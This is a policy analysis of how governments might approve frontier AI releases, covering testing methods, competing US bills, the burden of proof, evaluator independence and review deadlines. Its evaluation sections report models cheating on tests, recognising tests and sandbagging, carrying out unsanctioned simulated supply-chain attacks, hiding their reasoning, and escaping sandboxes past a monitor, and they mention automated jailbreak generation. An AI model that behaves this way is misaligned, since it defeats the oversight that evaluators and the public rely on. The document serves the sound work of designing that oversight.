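Neither press account gives a score or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether an independent team would have made the same decision. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had related problems. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, AISI published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that the real target relies on) in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had.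 OpenAI's decision is good evidence that internal testing can stop a release, but it doesn't show what standard OpenAI applies or whether another company would apply the same one.

### When the results mislead

**Weak elicitation** leads testers to underestimate a model, for example when they give it poor tools or too little computing time. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changed both the ability it measured and the apparent speed of progress. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it too few attempts, because an attacker who can see when an exploit works needs only one success. If a model completes an attack in 5 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50.

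Evaluators can remedy this by raising the budget until scores stop improving and by fixing trivial obstacles. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes had trouble in SecureBio's tests because it submitted code with indentation errors. Extra attempts can run in parallel, so they add more expense than delay. Building better tools takes perhaps a week, and fine-tuning the model for a dangerous task takes perhaps another, but different people can do the two at the same time. Even after these steps, the authority needs the safety margin below the cut-off.

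**Evaluation awareness.** A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than usual or hide an ability. Test environments contain more clues than their designers intend. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures.

Evaluators can't easily tell from what a model writes how often this happens. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol much less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was in a test. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so. METR saw substantial situational awareness in the same model, along with reasoning about the test environment, which makes the first, more reassuring explanation less likely.

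Rare misbehaviour also takes many more runs to detect if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a model sabotages one real task in 1,000 and behaves the same way in tests, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing sabotage at least once. If it recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, they need about 15,000.

Evaluators can base tests on records of actual use to make them more realistic, and can run each task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. A difference in behaviour is a warning, but finding none proves little if the model recognises both versions as tests. Writing the realistic tests takes weeks, but evaluators can do this before the filing. Running both versions adds two or three days, and examining the differences perhaps a week. To check for deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, evaluators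 can also train the model briefly on correct answers. A sudden jump in its score suggests that it was holding back, but it may also have learned from the training. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and an authority would do well to use more than one.

**Hidden reasoning.** Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it to work out why a model did something. OpenAI has described this reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but has warned that this might change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

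*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out its working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

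AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there. A newer model, which AISI did not identify, escaped undetected in 32 per cent of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

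These tests measured what models could do when instructed, and AISI has no figures for how often models do the same in ordinary use. OpenAI may be right that most reasoning is easy to follow, but evaluators would be unwise to treat clean reasoning as proof of good conduct. They should measure what each new model can do without writing out its reasoning, which takes a day or two, and test the developer's monitors with and without the reasoning text, which takes about a week. If the monitors work only with the reasoning text, the authority should count them as a weaker safeguard.

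The public may get a different model from the one evaluators tested. METR's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 and concern an early snapshot, but were published 47 days later, on 9 November (METR, 2026). A developer can do a good deal of further training in that time. It can also change a model's safeguards without changing its weights. For example, Anthropic updated the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to describe a revised safeguard that passes users working on advanced language model development to an Opus model.

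An approval rule can require the developer to freeze the model's weights on filing and submit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The filing should identify the filters, instructions and monitoring software in the same way. If the developer then makes a small change, the evaluators can rerun the automated tests in two days and repeat the longer tests that the change affects, usually within a week. More substantial training should restart the review. The main drawback is that the developer loses several weeks it would otherwise have spent improving the model.

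### What AI can speed up

AI can do much of the reading. People would need 2,500 hours, or about 62 staff-weeks, to read 5,000 transcripts at half an hour each. If a model read them first and flagged 200, people could check those and a random 100 of the others in 150 hours, or less than four staff-weeks. AISI already uses an AI monitor to look for cheating, and has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

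However, AI monitors miss some cases, and The Decoder notes that AISI's cheating figures are lower bounds for this reason. If the random 100 contained no missed cases, the evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of the unflagged transcripts did, but that could still be as many as 144. Evaluators can't rely on asking the tested model instead, since models described their rule-breaking as wrong in fewer than half the cases. Using a monitor from a different developer would be sensible, in case models from the same company miss the same things.

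AI can also search for weaknesses in safeguards. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, even against the best-defended systems. Such a search can run overnight, leaving specialists free to judge how dangerous the answers are. Another AISI tool stops a test once its result is precise enough and moves the remaining computing time to tests whose results are still uncertain. Together these tools could cut the first round of testing from weeks to days, and they should save more time as models improve.

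Other parts of the evaluation take as long as they did before. Cells still need time to grow, and testing what novices can do in a laboratory requires novices to do the work themselves. A developer's engineers still need time to repair a broken filter. AI can help write harder tasks, but experts have to confirm that the tasks measure something dangerous and that the model didn't pass by a trick. As automated tests get quicker, a growing share of the four weeks will go to this slower work, and cutting the review to one week would mean giving up most of it.

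## Deciding who may block a release, and by what standard

Some of the American proposals of 2025 and 2026 let the developer decide whether to release a model after testing, whatever the evaluators found. Others let the Commerce Department stop a release if it can show a serious enough danger, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act makes the developer wait for permission. The proposals also differ on who should test the model and who should pay for the testing.

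### Six proposals compared

| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | Ground for blocking | Effect of a bad result | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI, with private assessors | Developer | None | Possible liability later | Nothing to appeal |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy Department | Developer, once it has taken part in testing | Failure to take part | Report on the risks | Federal courts, over penalties |
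| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered private evaluators | Developer, unless the government intervenes | Foreseeable, imminent risk of large-scale harm | Alert to the Commerce Department | Federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Licensed private evaluators | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Imminent catastrophic risk | Recommended corrections, or referral to the Secretary | Hearing, then federal courts |
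| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Private evaluators | Commerce Department regulator | Lack of approval | No release | Federal courts |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the company | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | Unacceptable danger; models must also meet government standards | Penalties, or a block | Federal courts |

The details of the FRONTIER Act come from the July bill. The November revision keeps the private evaluators and the power to block a release, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a statute creates no special route of appeal, a company can normally challenge a final agency decision in federal court.

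### Tests that leave the decision to the developer

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company would have to let CAISI test its model but could release it the day after a bad result. The main restraint would be liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor (a general immunity for companies that followed the rules). The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part of the blueprint to define, because OpenAI states it as a single principle and the other obligations depend on it for their force. The test would still have some effect on liability, because a company that released a model against CAISI's warning would have trouble convincing a jury that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

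The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, appears stricter, but it would not ban a model for doing badly in tests. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code and weights on request. The act would ban anyone from deploying a covered model without complying, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would report the risks it found and advise Congress on permanent rules.

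Even this goes further than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly asked for. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that he wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

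### Blocking on proof of danger

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that an agency should have remedies against developers, possibly through the courts. The draft bill it circulated in October is more specific. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. On this account, the government could not block a model for helping someone make a chemical weapon, although Anthropic's own safety policy covers chemical weapons. The July FRONTIER Act has the same casualty and damage figures but a longer list of causes, including chemical, radiological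 and nuclear weapons.

Both texts give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours begin when the evaluators complete their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, they begin when an evaluator determines that the danger exists. If an evaluator found the danger on day 3 of a 30-day assessment, the government would hear by day 6 under the FRONTIER Act but might not hear until day 33 under Anthropic's draft.

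Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release, and that passing it might forestall stronger regulation. Anthropic had told Politico that the draft contained the proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies".

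Hashim's point about today's law is plausible. Officials can currently improvise, as they did with export controls in June, and a law that allows blocking "only" on listed grounds might stop them. But the July FRONTIER Act similarly makes the Secretary's orders the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised decisions, but it makes the wording of the ground much more important.

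*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts how the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, became July's FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. The earlier draft let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model that an evaluator had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The advantage of using a judge is independence from both the company and the White House. However, the developer might release the model before the court ruled, and if it published the weights, winning the case would achieve little. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

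Critics of the FRONTIER Act mostly object that companies would still set their own limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies urged the Senate in September not to allow this. Hashim and colleagues confirm that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. ARI had already said in July, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), that the bill was an improvement but not yet good enough.

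Representative Trahan says she listened to critics and changed the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she says her office worked with Public Knowledge, a consumer group, to address its concerns. She also calls the bill the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced, though in December Hashim and colleagues said that of the SAFE AI Act draft.

She has also conceded on state law. Bullock had judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The July bill was narrower but still barred states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. None of the three proposals before Congress in December overrides stronger state laws, so a state could add its own approval rule. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July bill, had praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state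 patchwork", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Differing state standards would be a burden, but the strictest large state would probably decide for the whole country, since few developers would build a separate model for California.

### Approval and binding standards

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Under the bill, private evaluators would examine the model and the government would decide. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress was wrong to let social media companies regulate themselves. He called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and a law that would bind every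 company, not only the willing ones.

Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a model goes on sale unless officials notice a danger and act in time. Requiring approval removes that weakness, but it also gives officials power over every covered release, which they could use to punish a company they dislike. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory vetting, gives the order against Fable 5 as an example of this problem. GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the administration did not restrict it. When officials lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, they did not explain what had made the model safe. Third Way asks whether the administration would have issued the same order over a jailbreak of GPT-5.5, or whether it was predisposed to punish Anthropic after falling out with the company over military work.

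The SAFE AI Act draft would limit that discretion by having the government set safety standards that every covered model must meet. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Sara Jacobs defends the bill by saying that "no industry gets to police itself", and her office promises civil penalties and due process. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three proposals. Their main criticism is that most of it would take 18 months to come into effect. A standard that officials write in the first month could be out of date before developers have to meet it. Representative Don Beyer has said that the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

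### One borderline model under four standards

Suppose a company wants to sell a model as an online service. Anyone who gets past its safeguards would get real help making a known pathogen, and a skilled team needed 80 hours to get past them. The evaluators estimate a 1 in 200 chance that someone will use the model during its first year in an attack that kills more than 50 people. Such an attack would kill 2,000 people on average. Nobody has detected a plot. Customers would gain $2 billion from the model that year.

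| Standard | Likely outcome | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Release | A small chance that an attack starts a pandemic |
| Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Refusal | Evidence that the risk is far below 1 in 200 |
| Imminent risk, in the ordinary sense | Release | Signs that someone is preparing an attack |
| Safeguards must last 100 hours | Refusal | A repair that adds 20 hours |

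The first standard comes from the US House bill of July. Private evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. On the estimates above, the model would cause 10 deaths a year on average (2,000 ÷ 200). US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so those deaths amount to $100 million of harm against $2 billion of benefits, and the model passes easily.

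The calculation leaves out the worst case, though. If 1 attack in 100 started a pandemic that killed 5 million people, the average would rise to about 260 deaths, or $2.6 billion, and the model would fail. The result depends on whether the chance that an attack starts a pandemic is above or below about 0.75 per cent, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

The bill also doesn't specify what to compare the benefits with. If customers could get nine-tenths of the value from the company's previous model, the new one would add only $200 million. The treatment of risk is more careful. Evaluators ignore information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, unless the other source is another foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one.

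A more basic problem is that the acceptable risk has no upper limit. A model worth $200 billion a year could cause an average of 20,000 deaths a year and still break even. Supporters could reply that a very useful model might save more lives than it takes, for example by speeding up medical research. But the people who die in a pandemic may not be the ones who benefit from the model, and they have no say in the tradeoff.

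Under the July bill, the evaluator would recommend corrections to a model that failed this test, but the Secretary could block its release only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". "Imminent" ordinarily means about to happen, so without a known plot to misuse the model, it would probably still go on sale under Anthropic's draft.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm, so a model can present one today even if the attack is a year away. Read literally, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could block the borderline model. The developer's lawyers would reply that Congress must have meant the word to narrow the power. A court could agree with either side, which is a serious defect in a rule that officials may have to apply within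 days. Requiring imminence makes sense for an agent that is already escaping, but much less sense for an ability that strangers could misuse at any time after release.

A standard of "significant risk of catastrophic harm" would probably keep the model off the market. In a 1980 US Supreme Court case about benzene in workplaces, the lead opinion gave two examples to illustrate "significant risk". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. Those odds were for a single exposed person, so they don't translate directly, but a 1 in 200 chance of a mass killing would be hard to call insignificant. Officials would not have to estimate a model's benefits or predict when an attack might come. But they would need to publish a rough figure for "significant", or its meaning could change with each administration.

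A fixed standard might require safeguards to withstand attacks by a skilled team for 100 hours. The borderline model fails, but the developer knows what to repair. If a better filter raises the time to 120 hours, the model can go on sale, even if the evaluators still think the risk is close to 1 in 200. Fixed standards treat rivals equally and give a judge something definite to check. But they cover only the dangers that someone anticipated, and a developer can tune its safeguards to the test.

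The SAFE AI Act draft gives the Commerce Secretary a separate power to block, which could cover the rest, though how much will depend on the final wording. Hashim and colleagues describe a power over models that seem "unacceptably dangerous", while Jacobs describes emergency authority for a "serious and immediate danger". Officials could use the broader power against the borderline model even after the repair, but the narrower one would raise the same difficulty as "imminent".

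Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering another approach in September. Their draft combined the power to block a release with a duty of care, which normally means an obligation to take reasonable precautions. The duty concerns the company's conduct rather than the model's danger, so if rivals' safeguards also lasted about 80 hours, the company might well have met its duty even though the risk remained.

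An approval rule works best with fixed standards for known dangers and a "significant risk" clause for anything the standards miss. Weighing benefits is more useful when officials are writing the standards, because they have time to argue about the worst cases and can apply the same assumptions to every developer.

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying an order at a hearing. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, but a final one needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays off the market until officials approve it, so the developer has to wait while questions remain unresolved.

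The burden of proof is separate from how convincing the proof must be. In formal agency hearings, American law usually requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a claim must be more likely true than not. Here the Secretary would have to show by that standard that the risk exists, but not that an attack was more likely than not, which would be impossible to show for almost any catastrophe. Congress should write this distinction into the statute, because a company could otherwise argue that a 1 in 200 chance of an attack falls far short of the standard.

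Suppose reviews of 10 models a year end without settling whether the models are dangerous, and 2 of them are. All 10 go on sale if the government bears the burden of proof, while all 10, including the 8 harmless ones, stay off the market if the developers bear it. If each harmless model would have been worth $500 million, blocking all 10 costs $4 billion, or $2 billion for each dangerous model blocked. Blocking the borderline model would not be worth $2 billion on the evaluators' first estimate of $100 million in expected harm, but it would be once they allowed for a 1 in 100 chance of a pandemic.

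This comparison probably overstates the drawbacks of putting the burden of proof on developers. They control most of the evidence, including the training records and the version of the model without refusals. A company that has to prove safety has a reason to hand these over and pay for better tests, so fewer cases would end in doubt. If the government has to prove danger instead, the company benefits from inconclusive tests. A developer shouldn't benefit from uncertainty that its own model created, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests.

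However, nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so a hostile official could always demand one more test. The burden of proof could therefore be split. The developer would have to show that the model meets the published standards, which is a task it can finish. Officials who then wanted to refuse approval on other grounds would have to prove a significant risk.

### Appeals

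Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer can appeal by asking for an expedited hearing within the department, then going to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and finally to the appeals court there. Sending every case to the same courts should make rulings more consistent and give the judges some experience with this kind of evidence.

Judges reviewing an agency's decision usually check whether officials followed the statute and gave reasons that the evidence supports, rather than repeating the tests. A developer would therefore struggle to win by arguing that the evaluators had misjudged the biology, but it might well win by showing that officials had approved a rival's model with the same results. A court could use evidence like the comparison between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, provided the statute set a standard that applied to both models.

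Frontier models age quickly, so if a court case takes six months, a company that wins may regain the right to sell a model that the company's newer model has already overtaken. The department's internal hearing is therefore likely to matter more than the later stages, and the people who conduct it need to understand the tests. The July bill provides for expert panels to advise on evaluators' licences. An approval law could use similar panels, made up of people who took no part in the original review, to hear technical objections to a refusal.

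Outsiders may also want to challenge an approval. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, officials make no formal decision when a release goes ahead, and American courts rarely order an agency to enforce a law. Under an approval rule, the approval is itself a decision, so somebody with enough at stake could contest it. They would need evidence, but PolicyRisk's *HR9925* notes that the July FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a report may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, but the authority could publish its conclusions and reasons.

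### Government or private evaluators

The Washington Examiner article explains why the government might license private evaluators instead of paying CAISI. Adequate tests do not exist yet, and nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe, so the science has to develop quickly. The article argues that private evaluators can develop it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues similarly in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He expects fixed rules to fail and wants a competitive market of evaluators who are accountable for real-world outcomes. OpenAI also backed mandatory third-party reviews in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

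Competition could produce better tests, but the government would still need its own experts. Under the July bill, each applicant for a licence submits a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. Officials who couldn't design a good test would have trouble judging whether a plan is adequate. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch.

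The strongest objection to private evaluators, as to the auditors in Illinois, is that the developer chooses and pays them. Anthropic's draft would prohibit payment that depends on the results, so a developer could not offer a bonus for a favourable report, but it could still hire a different evaluator after an unfavourable one. The July FRONTIER Act is stricter. It would require evaluators to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year.

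The bill would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified did not meet the benefit test. An evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This would give evaluators a good reason to document problems. But PolicyRisk reports that they would have broad immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent to poor evaluations.

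That threat is weak if officials wait for a disaster. Suppose a careless evaluator clears 20 models, each with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of them will cause one in that time. The authority would learn much more by retesting a few of the models itself.

Developers could also shop around for a lenient evaluator. Suppose each of five evaluators has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a particular danger. If the authority picks one at random, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will miss the danger. A developer that could privately consult all five would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one that missed it. To prevent this, the authority could assign the evaluators and pay them from fees it charges developers.

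Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that remedy on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead gave some factories a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest, though rechecking would cost more because a frontier model is harder to measure than chimney smoke.

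Independent evaluators also need reliable records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. Without such records, an evaluator who arrives after an incident may have only the developer's reconstruction of it. This is a reason to place evaluators inside companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act would, so that they could watch tests as they run and see problems that never reach a formal filing.

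Government evaluators could also run classified cyber tests without passing the details to a contractor, and they could publish their findings without the developer's approval, which METR needed for GPT-5.6 Sol. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may start to see its problems as its engineers do, and some will hope for a job there at several times their government salary. The authority could move them to another company every year or two and bar them from joining a developer they had recently examined.

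Independence from developers doesn't guarantee independence from politicians. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary decides whether to block a model and appoints the Under Secretary who licenses the evaluators. The Secretary's department also promotes American business abroad. A private evaluator's written finding would make it harder for a Secretary to approve a favoured company's model without proper scrutiny or invent a danger in a rival's, especially if the law required the Secretary to explain publicly any departure from the finding. The MONITOR Act, under which private evaluators assess models and the government decides, could provide this check if the authority rather than the developer chose the evaluator. CAISI could then run the classified tests and recheck a sample of the private ones.

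## Setting the deadline and the capacity to meet it

An approval law needs a deadline for the authority's review and a rule for what happens if the authority misses it. The authority also needs enough staff to meet the deadline. American regulators of drugs, mergers and aircraft have worked under time pressure for decades, and an AI regulator would face some of the same difficulties.

### How long, and from when

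With four weeks of testing, a 30-day deadline would leave officials two days to decide and no time for any wait before testing starts. A 45-day deadline would leave 17 days for the wait and the decision. Sixty days would allow more slack, but a company that releases a new model every three months could spend two-thirds of its time waiting for approval. About 45 days seems a sensible starting point, with a shorter deadline for modest updates.

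The total wait depends partly on when the review period starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a wholly new drug in 10 months, but since 2012 that period has started only after a 60-day check of the application, so the target is effectively a year from submission. An AI authority could do its check in two business days, using a fixed list of documents and confirming that evaluators can run the model. If officials report no gaps by then, the filing should count as complete. Without this rule, they could keep postponing the start by finding one missing item at a time.

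The countdown to the deadline should pause while the developer owes the evaluators an answer or a repair. If the evaluators ask a question on day 8 and get the answer on day 12, a 45-day review ends on day 49. The countdown should not pause when the authority is short of staff, because understaffing could then never make it miss a deadline. Officials might still ask an unnecessary question on day 44 to gain time, so the authority should publish the total time from filing to decision, including the pauses.

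Talks before filing save time, but they can also hide delay. In European merger control, the Commission has 25 working days for a first review, yet companies often spend months beforehand discussing drafts with officials. Rolling submission is easier to track. The FDA lets makers of certain drugs for serious conditions submit finished parts of an application early, although the target review period begins only when the last part arrives. AI developers could likewise file each part of a risk report as they finish it.

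### Why a busy authority slows down so sharply

Filings pile up when they arrive almost as fast as staff can deal with them. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,

average stay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If an authority can finish 3 reviews a month and receives 2 filings a month, the average time from filing to decision is 1 / (3 − 2) = 1 month. If filings rise by 35 per cent to 2.7 a month, the average time more than triples, to 1 / (3 − 2.7) = 3.3 months.

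| Filings a month | Share of time staff are busy | Average stay | Undecided after 1 month | Undecided after 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.7 months | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 67% | 1 month | 37% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 83% | 2 months | 61% | 37% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3.3 months | 74% | 55% |

The formula assumes that developers file at random times, independently of one another, and that the authority reviews one model at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that reviews average a third of a month but vary widely in length, that no developer withdraws, and that filing and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to reach a steady state.

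A real authority would not match these assumptions exactly. If three teams each took an average of a month per model, total capacity would be the same, but the average time from submission to decision would rise from 1 and 3.3 months to 1.4 and 3.7, because no review could draw on all the staff at once. More uniform review times would reduce delays. If a single team took exactly a third of a month to review every model, the averages would fall to 0.7 and 1.8 months. In every case, though, delays grow steeply as the authority nears full capacity.

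AI companies tend to release models close together, which makes a deadline harder to meet. In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 on the 18th, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. If those had been filing dates, and an authority with no backlog had evaluated the models in order, taking 10 days over each, it would have finished Opus 4.5 on 27 December, 33 days after the filing and three days past a 30-day deadline.

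Screening shortens the queue more than any change to the deadline. Forty covered models a year is 3.3 a month, above the capacity of 3, so the backlog would grow by about four models a year. If screening sends only 10.8 of them to full review, as in the earlier example, arrivals drop to 0.9 a month and the average time waiting and under review drops to about half a month.

A priority lane speeds up decisions on the models in it and delays decisions on the others. Suppose there are 2 filings a month and a quarter of the models go to the front of the queue, without interrupting a review already under way. Their average time from filing to decision falls from 30 days to 18, while everyone else's rises to 34. That delay is worthwhile for a repaired safeguard or a model that defenders urgently need for patching software, but it would not be if companies could get into the lane merely by claiming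 commercial urgency.

### When the authority misses the deadline

OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". It doesn't specify how long the deadline should be. OpenAI wants to protect iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive versions and learning from each, and it objects to relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper". Developers could share models with other evaluators in the meantime. There is also a fairness argument for allowing release, since a company can't hire more government testers and arguably shouldn't lose sales because Congress funded too few.

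CAISI could not block a release under the blueprint, so if it missed the deadline, the public would lose only a test report and some advice. Under an approval law with the same default, known as deemed approval, a missed deadline would legally clear a model before its evaluation was finished.

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". It accepts that keeping a government censor from standing between a company and its customers is a legitimate aim, but would rather match funding to the workload or give the agency a time-limited extension. The objection is stronger if developers can choose when to file, because a company with a doubtful model could wait until three rivals had filed and then submit its own, hoping the authority would run out of time.

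If no model can be released without a decision, a government could hold back a company's model by leaving the file unread, and would never have to give reasons. Under deemed approval, where a model is approved if the authority misses the deadline, a government that disliked regulation could cut the authority's staff so that models are approved without review.

The queue example can illustrate the choice with rough numbers. In it, developers file 24 models a year, the authority can finish 3 reviews a month, the deadline is one month, and one model in ten is dangerous. Staff complete every review, even if the model has already gone on sale.

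| Rule for a missed deadline | Models released before a decision, per year | Dangerous models among them | Total extra waiting for harmless models, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | 8.8 | 0.9 | None |
| One extension of a month, then deemed approval | 3.2 | 0.3 | 5 months |
| No release until a decision | None | None | 8 months |

One extension removes almost two-thirds of the danger with a little under two-thirds of the delay, so on these figures it is a compromise between safety and speed. Its main advantage, which the calculation does not include, is that officials can use the extra month for the cases that worry them most.

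American merger control has had a default close to deemed approval since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the merger can go ahead. If they want a closer look, they issue a "second request" for documents, and the companies normally have to wait until 30 days after they have complied. In the 2021 fiscal year the agencies issued second requests for 65 of 3,520 reported deals, or about 2 per cent, so the short deadline served mainly to identify the few that needed months of study.

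That was also the year the system came under strain. Filings had more than doubled from 1,637 the year before, and in August 2021 the FTC said it could not fully investigate every deal in time. It began warning companies by letter that its investigation was still open and that they would be merging at their own risk. It could do this because it can sue to undo a completed merger, though the process may be messy. An AI authority could send a similar letter about an online service and have the service withdrawn later, but the letter would be useless against published weights. Most mergers also threaten higher prices rather than mass deaths, so a merger regulator can tolerate more mistakes.

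A better rule for AI would make the outcome of a missed deadline depend on the screening result. If a model scored below every cut-off but the authority had still called it in for review, it could go on sale when the deadline passed. A flagged model would get one extension, with a published reason signed by a senior official, and would then stay off the market until the authority decided. To prevent the authority from delaying indefinitely, the developer could ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date, and the court would not have to judge the biology. A missed deadline should never allow a developer to publish a model's weights.

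### Drug review and decisions at the last minute

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their products, and the agency promised in return to meet time targets. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. By 2008 the FDA aimed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Fees covered about half of the $680 million that the agency expected to spend on new drug reviews that year. If the FDA misses a target, the drug stays unapproved until the agency approves it.

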